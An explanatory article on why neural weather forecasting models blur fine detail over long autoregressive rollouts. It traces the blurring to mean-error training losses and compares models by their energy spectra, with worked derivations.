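# Why AI weather models blur in long forecasts, and why a run without visible faults may still not be a stable forecast

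## How a learned weather model makes a long forecast

A learned weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from patterns in decades of past weather, without solving the equations of atmospheric motion. Given the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, the network predicts its state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, the operator repeatedly feeds the output back in as the next input. Since 2022, such models have matched and then passed the best physics-based forecasts on standard measures of accuracy out to about ten days. But forecasts made of many steps can go wrong. In some models, the maps lose detail and the extremes weaken. In others, small-scale noise builds up until the values grow out of control. A third group has neither problem, but its predicted weather stops changing.

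### The data and the six-hour step

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis (a gridded reconstruction of past weather) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Satellites, weather stations and aircraft leave gaps in their observations of the atmosphere. For the daily forecast, ECMWF combines these observations with a short physics-based forecast to produce a best estimate, called the analysis, from which the next forecast starts, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. To make ERA5, ECMWF applied the same procedure to the historical record, using a single version of its physics-based model. ERA5 reaches back to 1940 and has a grid spacing of 31 km and 137 vertical levels, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). The first data from its successor, ERA6, which has a 14 km spacing, should appear towards the end of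 2027.

ERA5 is therefore partly model output. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the standard benchmark for these models, treats ERA5 as the truth but warns that its rainfall sometimes differs greatly from rain-gauge measurements. ERA5 is much more reliable for large-scale pressure, wind and temperature above the surface.

The training data usually has a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees of latitude and longitude. The grid has 721 rows and 1,440 columns, or 1,038,240 points, which are about 28 km apart at the equator and closer together towards the poles. The state of the atmosphere at each point consists of temperature, wind, humidity and a few other quantities at several heights. One model, GraphCast, uses 227 numbers per point, so a single state holds about 235 million values.

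Write $X_0$ for the state at the start. The network is a function $f$, and training adjusts it until $f$ turns the ERA5 state at one time into a close match for the ERA5 state six hours later. A forecast then goes

$$\hat X_1 = f(X_0), \quad \hat X_2 = f(\hat X_1), \quad \ldots, \quad \hat X_n = f(\hat X_{n-1}).$$

Feeding a network's output back in as its next input is called autoregression, and a long chain of such steps is a rollout. The lead time is the time from the start of the forecast to the moment being predicted. Observations enter only through the initial state $X_0$. From the second step on, the input is the network's own output, including its errors.

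A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight models for two years, or 2,920 steps each. If each step weakened some feature of the map by 1 percent, two thirds of it would remain after 40 steps and nothing measurable after 2,920. If each step instead strengthened the feature by 1 percent, it would be about 1.5 times as strong after ten days and about four trillion times as strong after two years. Real networks do not act this uniformly, but a fault too small to notice in a ten-day forecast can still determine what a two-year run looks like.

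### FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and what followed

Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities released *FourCastNet* in February 2022. The model is a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that cuts the map into small patches. It mixes information between the patches with Fourier transforms, which describe a map as a sum of waves. Each step moves 20 variables forward by six hours. The developers trained the model first on single steps, then on the summed error of two steps, with the second starting from the model's own output. Its accuracy was comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based model for about three days and somewhat lower after that.

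Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) followed in November. It also used a transformer, with height as a third dimension. The researchers mainly worried about the number of steps. In seven-day forecasts, accuracy fell dramatically with a one-hour model (168 steps), quickly with a six-hour model (28 steps), and far less with a 24-hour model (seven steps). So they trained four separate networks, for 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and chained as few steps as possible. A 23-hour forecast uses the six-hour network three times, the three-hour network once and the one-hour network twice, while a ten-day forecast uses the 24-hour network ten times. The training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, was the average absolute error.

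GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, uses the average squared error instead. It is a graph neural network that passes information along the edges of nested triangular meshes covering the globe. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, gave it the current state and the one six hours earlier, and had it output the change to add to the current state. During training they lengthened the rollout from one step to twelve, or three days, and averaged the squared error over all the steps. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat ECMWF's best single forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time.

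ECMWF ran these three models daily, alongside Microsoft's Aurora, until May 2026. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) calls them "first-generation" and "increasingly out of date", and lists the systems that weather services now run themselves: AICON in Germany, GEML in Canada, and AIGFS and AIGEFS in the United States. ECMWF's own system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has two forms. AIFS Single, in operation since February 2025, makes one forecast at a time. AIFS ENS, in operation since July 2025, runs four times a day and makes 51 forecasts of 15 days each time. ECMWF moved both to version 2 on 12 May 2026.

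The two forms are trained differently. ECMWF trained AIFS Single with squared error as the loss (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025), and AIFS ENS with a score for whole sets of forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* lists two more recent models trained that way, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's FGN.

The basic procedure has changed little. AIFS ENS still starts from the physics-based system's analysis and moves forward in repeated steps, and the number of steps remains a concern. In December 2026, ECMWF began experimental forecasts for up to six weeks ahead with a variant that uses 24-hour steps to limit the accumulation of errors (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). A six-week forecast therefore takes 42 steps instead of the 168 needed with six-hour steps. However, much of the published evidence on long rollouts comes from the first generation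 of models.

### Physics-based forecasts: one run or fifty

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and steps the equations of fluid motion and heat forward in time. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. Each step starts from the result of the last, so this is also a rollout. Lam and colleagues note that the physical equations do not lead to blurred predictions, so feeding output back in cannot by itself blur a forecast.

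For years the benchmark was ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES), a single ten-day run on a grid of about 9 km that takes around an hour on a supercomputer. ECMWF first made HRES identical to the central run of its ensemble, then removed the duplicate in an upgrade announced on 12 May (ECMWF, 2026). The old HRES data stream is now called "ENS control".

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period whose differences show how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF's consists of the control run and 50 others, which start from slightly different states and include small random changes to the physics. Each of the 50 is a possible course of the weather. If they place a deep storm in 50 different spots, their average has one wide, shallow dip in pressure that appears in none of the runs. In the comparison by Rasp and colleagues, the ensemble average still has a smaller typical error than HRES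 after about two days for pressure and temperature, and sooner for wind and humidity. Training that rewards a network for small average errors can therefore push it towards the same kind of map, the average of all possible outcomes.

### Chaos and the two-week limit

The atmosphere is chaotic. Two states that differ by less than any instrument could detect drift apart until they are no more alike than two random days from the same season. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can be predicted at most around 15 days ahead, and around 10 in current practice. Better models and better starting states would each supply about half of the missing five days. Some slower influences, such as the ocean, last longer, but they are weak a few weeks ahead.

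A two-year run can't be expected to predict which days it will rain in Paris in its second spring. It should be judged on whether its weather is plausible for the season, which requires different measures from those used for a five-day forecast.

### Scores and spectra

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the usual measure of how far a forecast misses. With $f_i$ for the forecast at grid point $i$, $o_i$ for the true value and $N$ for the number of points,

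$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - o_i)^2}.$$

The weights $w_i$ correct for the smaller area of grid cells near the poles. A common test case is the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly halfway through the mass of the atmosphere, because it traces the large highs and lows. Bi and colleagues report five-day forecast errors that correspond to about 30 metres for Pangu-Weather, 34 for ECMWF's physics-based model and 49 for a single FourCastNet run. Because the misses are squared, one miss of 10 metres counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 metre.

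The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether the forecast puts the unusual weather in the right places. It starts from the climatology $c_i$, the long-term average for that place and time of year, and compares departures from it, $f'_i = f_i - c_i$ and $o'_i = o_i - c_i$:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f'_i o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f'^2_i \;\sum_i w_i o'^2_i}}.$$

A perfect forecast has an ACC of 1, and the benchmark assigns climatology a 0. By ECMWF's rule of thumb, the forecast positions of highs and lows have lost their practical value once ACC falls below 0.6. ACC doesn't detect when a forecast's departures from climatology are all too weak by the same factor, which matters for blurring. Halving every departure makes each heatwave and storm half as strong but leaves the score unchanged, because the factor of one half cancels in the calculation.

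An energy spectrum fills part of that gap. Take the temperature at every grid point along one circle of latitude and split this record into waves with a Fourier transform. The wavenumber $k$ is the number of complete waves that fit around the circle. At 45 degrees north the circle is about 28,300 km long, so wavenumber 10 means waves of 2,830 km, the size of a large weather system, and wavenumber 100 means waves of 283 km. If $F_k$ is the strength of wave $k$ and $C$ the length of the circle, Rasp and colleagues define the energy at that wavenumber as

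$$S_k = 2C\,|F_k|^2 \quad (k \ge 1),$$

and average the result over the latitudes between 30 and 60 degrees. "Energy" here just means the amount of variability, for temperature as well as for wind.

The usual plot has long waves on the left and short ones on the right, and the curve for real weather slopes down steeply to the right. A forecast whose curve falls below ERA5's at the right-hand end has lost fine detail, which is blurring, while one whose curve rises above ERA5's there has too much small-scale variability, often noise. The HRES curve hardly changes with lead time, but the curve for the ensemble average drops further as lead time increases, first at the short waves and later at longer ones.

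A spectrum doesn't show where weather features are, so a forecast's spectrum can match ERA5's even if every storm is in the wrong place. Rasp and colleagues therefore call a matching spectrum necessary but not sufficient for realism. Averaging over a band of latitudes can also hide small flaws. Lehmann and colleagues saw unphysical small-scale patterns in GraphCast's surface winds that their spectral test missed because the patterns covered too little of the map.

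### Four properties of a run

People often call a long run "stable" when they mean quite different things. Four properties need separate names:

- A run is bounded if its values never grow without limit. Pangu-Weather's two-year run was bounded in all nine variables that Lehmann and colleagues checked, although it settled into a global state that no longer changed with time.
- It is artifact-free if its maps show no visible unphysical patterns, such as stripes, speckle or checkerboards. A run that simply reproduced the climatological map for each date would pass this test for ever.
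- It is statistically stable if it is bounded and also keeps realistic averages, seasons, variability and spectra for as long as it runs. Aurora came close over two years, with a lasting seasonal cycle everywhere except high in the atmosphere.
- A forecast is skilful if it beats climatology because it uses information about the starting state. GraphCast's five-day forecasts are an example.

A model that is skillful in the first week can still fail later. GraphCast beat HRES out to ten days, but it blew up, meaning that its values grew uncontrollably, before the end of its two-year run. A statistically stable run can also lack skill. When Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora from pure random noise instead of a real atmosphere, the run still settled into realistic weather with the right seasons. It could not have been a forecast, because the noise held no information about the weather on any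 actual day.

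## Why training on average error rewards smooth forecasts

During training, the network sees each ERA5 state paired with only the one state that followed it. But similar states recur in four decades of data, and they develop differently. One Atlantic low deepens, while another that looked just like it on a 28 km grid fades. The grid leaves out all smaller motions, and *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (Brolly, 2026) points out that many arrangements of these missing motions fit the same coarse map, each leading to a different future. The network has to produce one output for all these cases, and the loss determines which output scores best.

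### The average of all possible outcomes

Take a single number, such as tomorrow's pressure at one grid point, and call it $Y$. Given the starting state $X_0$, $Y$ could take a range of values. Their average, weighted by how likely each value is, is the conditional mean, $m = E[Y \mid X_0]$. If the forecast is a single value $c$, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-c)^2 \mid X_0] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_0) + (c-m)^2.$$

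The variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are and does not depend on $c$. The term $(c-m)^2$ is zero only when $c = m$. The conditional mean is therefore the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, whatever kind of network produces it.

The loss adds up the errors of all grid points and variables, so the same argument applies to each number on the map separately. Every number can then be the best possible guess even though the map as a whole shows weather that could never occur. Rasp and colleagues describe this as models hedging their bets.

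Suppose that tomorrow's wind will blow at 10 metres per second, either from the west or from the south, with equal odds. The model predicts the eastward and northward parts of the wind separately, and the average of each is 5. Together they make a wind of only 7.1 metres per second from the south-west, which is weaker than either possible outcome. Rasp and colleagues found this kind of bias in GraphCast. Its wind speeds were too low, increasingly so at longer lead times, although neither part of the wind showed the bias on its own.

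### A storm in one of three places

Pangu-Weather's developers used absolute error, which has a different best forecast, the median. Raising $c$ slightly reduces the error for every outcome above $c$ and increases it for every outcome below. These effects balance when half of the probability lies on each side of $c$. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the median is the best forecast under absolute error.

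The median also smooths the forecast. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 30 hectopascals (hPa) at one of three places, each equally likely. The table gives the total expected error of three forecasts across the three places.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm at one of the three places | 1,200 | 40 |
| Dip of 10 hPa at all three places | 600 | 40 |
| No storm | 900 | 30 |

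Average squared error is lowest for the shallow dip at all three places, which is the conditional mean. Average absolute error is lowest for a forecast of no storm, because each place has only a one-in-three chance of a storm, so the median outcome there is normal pressure. The full storm is the only forecast that looks like real weather, but it doesn't minimise either error.

A forecast that picks one position for the storm does badly because a misplaced storm counts twice. Two times out of three, the forecast has a storm where there is none, which adds 30² = 900 to the squared error, and no storm where there is one, which adds another 900. Forecasters call this the double penalty. A forecast that leaves the storm out always has a squared error of 900, half that of a forecast that misplaces it.

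*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compared the two losses by training the public version of GraphCast further on the same schedule, once with squared error, which favours the mean, and once with absolute error, which favours the median. Both versions still smoothed fine detail too much, but the one trained with absolute error was moderately sharper at medium scales, from wavelengths of 1,250 km down to a few hundred kilometres.

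### When a good score means a worse map

Meteorologists knew about the double penalty long before they trained neural networks. A physics-based model with a finer grid produces more small features, so it can misplace more of them. Its score can get worse even as its maps become more realistic. Conversely, *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) notes that distortions such as blurring can artificially improve a score.

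*Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) describes a simple test with two identical circular patches of rain, one in the forecast and one in the observations. Each patch is 40 grid points across, and the distance between them varies up to 100 grid points. In some cases, smoothing alone noticeably lowered the RMSE. In others, the error hardly depended on the distance between the patches, because once the circles no longer overlap, a forecast that is 50 points off has the same error as one that is 100 points off.

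Rasp and colleagues found that changing the score reversed the ranking of models. ECMWF's HRES was the most skilful on a measure that sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy, but the blurrier forecasts ranked above it on RMSE. A score like RMSE is used only to judge the finished forecasts of a physics-based model, whereas training a learned model also adjusts its weights to lower that score. The network therefore learns to blur where blurring lowers the score.

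### How much damping lowers the error

Subich and colleagues work out how strong an uncertain forecast should be. Measure the weather as departures from climatology, and scale the true values so that their variance is 1. Let the forecast $X$ have standard deviation $s$, which is its typical strength, and correlation $r$ with the truth $Y$. Expanding the square gives

$$E[(X-Y)^2] = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY] = s^2 + 1 - 2sr.$$

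The slope of this expression with respect to $s$ is $2s - 2r$, so the error is lowest at $s = r$, where it equals $1 - r^2$. A forecast with realistic strength has $s = 1$ and an error of $2 - 2r$. Climatology has $s = 0$ and an error of 1.

| Correlation $r$ | Realistic strength ($s=1$) | Best strength ($s=r$) | Climatology ($s=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
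| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At an anomaly correlation of 0.6, shrinking every forecast departure from climatology to 60 percent of its size lowers the mean squared error by a fifth. The smoother forecast contains no new information, and its anomaly correlation is unchanged. It has only 36 percent of the real variance, because variance scales with the square of the departures' size.

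At a correlation of 0.3, the realistic forecast has an error 40 percent larger than climatology's, even though it contains some information about the day in question and climatology contains none. Shrunk to 30 percent, the same forecast has an error 9 percent smaller than climatology's. A forecast with realistic strength has a larger error than climatology whenever its correlation is below 0.5.

The conditional mean satisfies $s = r$ because its covariance with the truth equals its own variance, which gives $sr = s^2$. A network that has learned the conditional mean therefore damps its forecasts by the best amount, without being given a measure of how predictable the weather is.

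Damping is useful for some purposes. If someone must forecast a single temperature for Saturday and loses money in proportion to the square of the error, their best choice is the conditional mean. Beucler and colleagues add that smoothing can help keep a forecast stable. But a smoothed forecast is a poor guide to how strong the wind might get.

### Why small features lose the most

The double penalty falls much harder on small features than on large ones. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, give a formula for a wave of height $A$ that repeats $l$ times around the globe. If the forecast shifts the wave by an angle $\Delta\theta$, measured from the centre of the Earth, the average squared error is

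$$A^2\,[1 - \cos(l\,\Delta\theta)].$$

A shift of 50 km, or 0.00785 radians, produces an error of 0.00077 $A^2$ at wavenumber 5, where the wave is about 8,000 km long, the size of the largest patterns in the jet stream. At wavenumber 200, where the wave is about 200 km long, the same shift produces an error of 0.999 $A^2$, roughly 1,300 times as large. Garg and colleagues give a ratio of 1,600 because they replace $1-\cos x$ with $x^2/2$. That approximation holds only when the shift is small compared with the wavelength, and 50 km is a quarter of the shorter wave's length.

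If the forecast leaves the wave out altogether, the error is $A^2/2$. For the 200 km wave, a forecast with the right height and a 50 km shift therefore has twice the error of a flat map. The two errors are equal when $\cos(l\,\Delta\theta) = 0.5$, which means a shift of one sixth of a wavelength. For the 200 km wave that is 33 km, while for the 8,000 km wave it is more than 1,300 km. (Garg and colleagues put the break-even point at about half a wavelength, but this does not follow from their formula.)

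The correlation between a wave and its shifted copy is $\cos(l\,\Delta\theta)$, so a shift of one sixth of a wavelength gives a correlation of 0.5, the same threshold as before. A forecast that places every cold front within 50 km of its true position is excellent by ordinary standards, but its squared error would be lower if it left out ripples along the front with a wavelength of only 200 km.

### The same rule at every wavelength

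A real weather map contains waves of all lengths. Subich and colleagues separate them with spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of a Fourier transform on a line. Their total wavenumber $k$ counts waves around the Earth's full 40,000 km circumference instead of around one circle of latitude, so wavenumber 100 corresponds to a wavelength of about 400 km at every latitude.

For a forecast $x$ and the truth $y$, write $P_k(x)$ and $P_k(y)$ for the energy at wavenumber $k$. The coherence $C_k$ is the correlation between forecast and truth at that wavenumber alone. By Parseval's theorem, the energy of a map is the sum of the energies of its waves, and the squared error splits up in the same way:

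$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sum_k \left[\,P_k(x) + P_k(y) - 2\sqrt{P_k(x)\,P_k(y)}\;C_k\,\right].$$

Each bracket is the expression $s^2 + 1 - 2sr$ again, multiplied by $P_k(y)$. The strength $s$ has become the amplitude ratio $\sqrt{P_k(x)/P_k(y)}$, and the correlation $r$ has become the coherence. The error is therefore lowest when, at every wavenumber,

$$\sqrt{\frac{P_k(x)}{P_k(y)}} = C_k.$$

The best forecast shrinks each wave to a fraction of its real height equal to its coherence. The fraction of energy the wave keeps is the square of its coherence, so waves with a coherence of 0.9 keep 81 percent of their energy, those with a coherence of 0.5 keep 25 percent, and those with a coherence of 0.1 keep 1 percent. Garg and colleagues derive the same energy loss from the conditional mean, showing that the energy missing at each wavenumber equals the part of the variance that the starting state does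 not determine.

A model trained only to reduce errors at grid points blurs fine structure first, because fine structure becomes unpredictable first. Larger patterns blur as the lead time grows. The average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble loses detail in the same order, even though it isn't trained.

### What happened inside GraphCast

An ideal network would follow this rule, but a real one might not. Subich and colleagues checked this by tracking a coarser version of GraphCast, with a one-degree grid, through its training. At regular intervals, they compared the amplitude ratio with the coherence for waves about 400 km long in the temperature roughly 1.5 km above sea level.

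The network began with random output but adjusted quickly, and after that the two curves stayed close together. At first the network flattened the 400 km waves because it couldn't yet predict them. As it learned to predict them better, the coherence rose and the waves partly grew back. Networks of this kind evidently learn to flatten fine detail faster than they learn to forecast it. Lengthening the training rollout to three days increased smoothing at the longer lead times.

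The strongest evidence that the loss is responsible comes from an experiment, since two curves moving together don't prove that one causes the other. Subich and colleagues continued training the full-size GraphCast with a loss that treats wave height and wave position separately, and most of the missing fine-scale energy came back. Versions trained with squared or absolute error stayed smooth, even though they used the same network, data and training schedule.

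The unmodified GraphCast smooths the temperature two metres above the ground very little. Mountains and valleys shape much of this field's fine detail, and the model receives a fixed map of ground elevation as an input, so that detail is entirely predictable despite its small scale. Training on squared error removes what the network can't predict, which in most other fields is the fine detail.

Subich and colleagues measured how much detail the unmodified GraphCast loses overall by running it through all of 2022 on its quarter-degree grid. They combined the spectra of all variables, with the same weights as in the loss, and compared them with those of ECMWF's analysis. The waves were noticeably too weak after a single six-hour step, and weaker at longer lead times. They defined the effective resolution as the wavelength at which the forecast has lost 25 percent of the real energy, or an amplitude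 ratio of 0.87.

At five days, GraphCast reaches this cut-off at wavenumber 32, a wavelength of about 1,250 km, although its grid could represent waves as short as 55 km. Waves shorter than 1,250 km still appear in the forecast, but all of them are too weak, and the shortest are the weakest. The researchers call the 25 percent cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would give a different wavelength.

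### Ten models compared

If the loss causes the blurring, models with different designs but similar losses should blur similarly. Garg and colleagues tested this on ten models. They ran 15-day forecasts with each model, starting from ERA5 data on 30 dates across all four seasons, and compared the spectra of the forecast wind and pressure patterns with ERA5's.

After one day, all ten spectra were close to ERA5's over most wavelengths. By day five, the seven models trained by comparing one forecast with one outcome, point by point, had less energy than ERA5 at short wavelengths. These seven include transformers, graph networks and a network that uses spherical harmonics. At day five, their energy fell below half of ERA5's near wavenumber 80, or 500 km. By day 15, it did so at about wavenumber 30, or 1,300 km. These figures use a cut-off of half the energy, so they aren't directly comparable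 with GraphCast's 1,250 km.

The other three models kept their fine-scale energy. ECMWF's AIFS ENS and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 were trained to improve a score for whole sets of forecasts. NVIDIA's Atlas is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into one possible outcome at a time. Neither approach rewards a model for predicting the average of all outcomes.

The researchers summarized each spectrum in a fidelity score. The score is based on the average absolute logarithm of the ratio of forecast energy to ERA5 energy over the first 200 wavenumbers. A perfect match scores 1. The last column below converts the score back into the typical factor by which the energy is too high or too low. The scores are for wind at 500 hPa on day five.

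| Model | Training compares | Fidelity score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | Sets of forecasts | 0.977 | 1.1 |
| AIFS ENS | Sets of forecasts | 0.946 | 1.3 |
| Atlas | Random samples (diffusion) | 0.938 | 1.3 |
| Aurora | Single forecasts | 0.798 | 2.5 |
| FuXi | Single forecasts | 0.693 | 4.1 |
| SFNO | Single forecasts | 0.679 | 4.4 |
| Pangu-Weather | Single forecasts | 0.663 | 4.7 |
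| GraphCast | Single forecasts | 0.615 | 5.9 |
| AIFS Single | Single forecasts | 0.592 | 6.5 |
| FengWu | Single forecasts | 0.341 | 21 |

The two versions of AIFS are the most informative pair because Garg and colleagues list them with the same network type, size and data sources but different losses. The energy in AIFS Single is typically wrong by a factor of 6.5, compared with 1.3 in AIFS ENS. SFNO and FourCastNet 3, both built on spherical harmonics, differ in a similar way.

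Still, comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the loss, because their developers also made different choices about data and training. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this, as does *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026), which found that several models weaken high values of storm-related quantities in week-long forecasts but did not attribute this to any model's loss. The ten-model comparison shows that the pattern is widespread, but the experiments on a single network are stronger evidence of its cause.

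A few models also fit the pattern imperfectly. Garg and colleagues report that Pangu-Weather has both too little and too much energy at its shortest wavelengths on day one. They also list it under squared error, although its developers used absolute error. By day 15, FengWu has far too much fine-scale energy, a different fault from blurring. The fidelity score drops whether a model has too little fine-scale energy or too much, so a low score alone does not show that a model is too smooth.

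*FastNet* (2025) supports the main result, reporting that a version of that model fine-tuned on squared error starts to lose energy at about wavenumber 10 and loses more over the first three days. Changing the training loss removes the incentive to blur, but it does not guarantee the right spectrum. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports significant blurring in NeuralGCM, a partly physics-based model trained on a score for sets of forecasts. The paper also finds too much fine-scale energy in GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, and in AIFS-CRPS, an ECMWF model trained on sets of forecasts.

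### The limit of long lead times

As the lead time grows, the correlation $r$ between forecast and truth falls towards zero, and so does the best strength $s = r$. The possible outcomes spread out until they cover the season's normal range of weather, and their average becomes climatology. For a date three months ahead, a network that minimized squared error perfectly would output almost the same smooth map every year.

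A realistic single forecast has twice the squared error of climatology in this limit, as the last row of the earlier table shows, so its RMSE is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41 percent. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) traces this result to work by Leith in 1974. It concludes that if a model's single forecasts score better than this at long lead times, the reason must be reduced variability.

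The advantage of smooth forecasts affects comparisons between GraphCast and HRES, whose forecasts stay sharp. Brenowitz and colleagues made the comparison fairer by averaging nine forecasts from each model, started 12 hours apart and all for the same moment. Averaging smooths every model's forecasts, so HRES gets the same benefit as the others. GraphCast's single forecasts had beaten those of HRES by a margin that grew with lead time. After averaging, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES were almost tied, and the remaining differences shrank with lead time.

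Smoothing explains part of GraphCast's lead in the original scores, but better forecasts also contributed. Subich and colleagues point out that when its developers compared it with other forecasts after allowing for the best possible blurring, it still had an advantage.

Brolly proves the long-range result for a wider class of models, including ones that add random variations to their forecasts. At each lead time, the expected squared error has three parts: the distance between the model's average forecast and the conditional mean of the truth, the spread of the model's forecasts, and a constant that training can't change. Any spread therefore adds to the loss, even if it matches the real uncertainty perfectly. As the lead time grows, the conditional mean approaches climatology, so the loss increasingly favours forecasts that are close to climatology and don't differ from one another.

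The proof extends to other losses that compare one forecast with one outcome. If such a loss has a single best state at long range, every forecast should converge to that state. For a loss based on unsquared distance, it is a kind of median of all the weather in the record.

Brolly tested this on simulated turbulence, a simplified version of large-scale motion in the atmosphere and ocean. A neural network had to correct a coarse simulation so that it behaved like a much finer one. One version produced a single forecast and was trained to minimize its distance from the true outcome. Another had the same design plus a random noise input, and was trained on a score for sets of forecasts.

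Both versions then ran for 100 simulated years. Even with the best training settings, the single-forecast version had too little energy at scales below about 25 km, and its maps were too smooth. The version with noise kept a realistic spectrum, and its spectral error was about 15 times smaller. This comparison is cleaner than one between finished weather models, although the turbulence is far simpler than weather.

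Real weather models train far short of this limit. GraphCast's loss covers only the first three days of a forecast, when much of the weather is still predictable. Climatology is the best forecast under squared error for a day a month ahead, but GraphCast's training never includes forecasts that long.

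## How repeated steps and multi-step training change the smoothing

A ten-day GraphCast forecast continues for a week beyond the longest rollout in the model's training. How smooth it becomes depends on two things that are easy to confuse. One is iteration, which every autoregressive model relies on, whatever its training looked like. The other is the training loss, which can measure the error of one step or of a whole rollout. Write $f^n$ for $n$ applications of the network and $X_n$ for the true state after $n$ steps. The one-step loss is

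$$L_1 = E\,\|f(X_0) - X_1\|^2,$$

and the multi-step loss over $T$ steps is

$$L_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T} E\,\|f^n(X_0) - X_n\|^2.$$

In one-step training, a network receives only ERA5 states as input, so it first receives its own output when someone uses it to make a forecast. In multi-step training, it also receives its own output as input.

### A linear example

Suppose the weather is a single number $x$, the departure from climatology at one place. Every six hours the atmosphere keeps 0.9 of this anomaly and adds unpredictable noise:

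$$x_{n+1} = 0.9\,x_n + \varepsilon_n.$$

If the noise has a variance of 0.19, the variance of $x$ stays at 1, because $0.9^2 + 0.19 = 1$. The noise averages zero, so the best one-step forecast under squared error is $0.9x$. A model that has learned this multiplies $x$ by 0.9 at every step.

| Lead time | Steps | Share of the anomaly left | Forecast variance | Real variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
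| 6 hours | 1 | 90% | 0.81 | 1 |
| 1 day | 4 | 66% | 0.43 | 1 |
| 3 days | 12 | 28% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 10 days | 40 | 1.5% | 0.0002 | 1 |

In the real system, new noise replaces the variance that fades. The forecast has no source of noise, so it only fades.

This decay is correct, because the conditional mean after $n$ steps is $0.9^n x_0$, the same as the repeated one-step forecast. With a linear system and perfect training, neither the rollout loss nor the step length changes the forecast. Training on a 12-step rollout would still give the factor 0.9, and a network with a 24-hour step would learn the factor 0.656 and reach the same ten-day forecast in ten steps.

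### Why blurring can level off

The atmosphere is not linear. Let $f$ be a perfect one-step network, so that $f(X_0) = E[X_1 \mid X_0]$, and assume that each state contains everything needed to predict the next. The best two-step forecast is then

$$E[X_2 \mid X_0] = E[f(X_1) \mid X_0],$$

while running the network twice gives

$$f(f(X_0)) = f\big(E[X_1 \mid X_0]\big).$$

The best forecast averages the results of applying $f$ to all possible intermediate states, while the rollout applies $f$ to the average of those states. The two agree when $f$ is linear, but in general they differ.

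When the storm could appear in one of three places, the network's first step produces a shallow dip in pressure at all three. On the map, these dips look the same as real shallow lows, which sometimes deepen. A network trained on single steps may therefore deepen the dips too, so its rollout can be sharper than the conditional mean.

Large weather systems also keep producing fine detail. Their winds squeeze broad temperature contrasts into narrow fronts, and a network that has learned this process repeats it at every step. Suppose each step halves the strength of the existing detail, while the large-scale flow adds new detail at 0.3 of the normal strength. The strength then falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and eventually settles at 0.6. Because energy is proportional to the square of strength, the forecast has by then lost 64 percent of its fine-scale energy, but it loses no more as long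 as the large systems stay strong.

In published spectra, blurring levels off in some models and keeps growing in others. *HEAL-ViT* (2024) reports that most learned models have fairly constant spectra after about three days, but Garg and colleagues found further losses between day 5 and day 15. In *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), individual forecasts from SFNO, the network built on spherical harmonics, keep their spectra as lead time grows, whereas GraphCast and the single-forecast AIFS keep blurring. A constant spectrum can still be too weak, and the SFNO forecasts are also blurred, which the paper attributes to squared error and the large six-hour step.

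### Training on the whole rollout

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast with 311,000 updates to its weights. The first 300,000 used the error of a single step. Over the last 11,000, they lengthened the rollout by one step every 1,000 updates, up to the full twelve. They traced the error at every step back through the whole chain, so the weights changed according to how the first six hours of a forecast affected its error three days in.

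A network can reduce that later error by producing maps that work better as inputs, without the small faults that would grow over the following steps. It can also reduce the error by leaving out features whose positions will be uncertain by day three.

The first effect matters most for models with very short steps. STRATA, which imitates a physics-based model on a 4.9 km grid, advances ten minutes per step, so a one-day run takes 144 steps. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) reports that artifacts built up in STRATA's rollouts after one-step training. Further training on up to four steps, with the loss computed only on the last one, suppressed most of the instability and was key to stable 24-hour runs.

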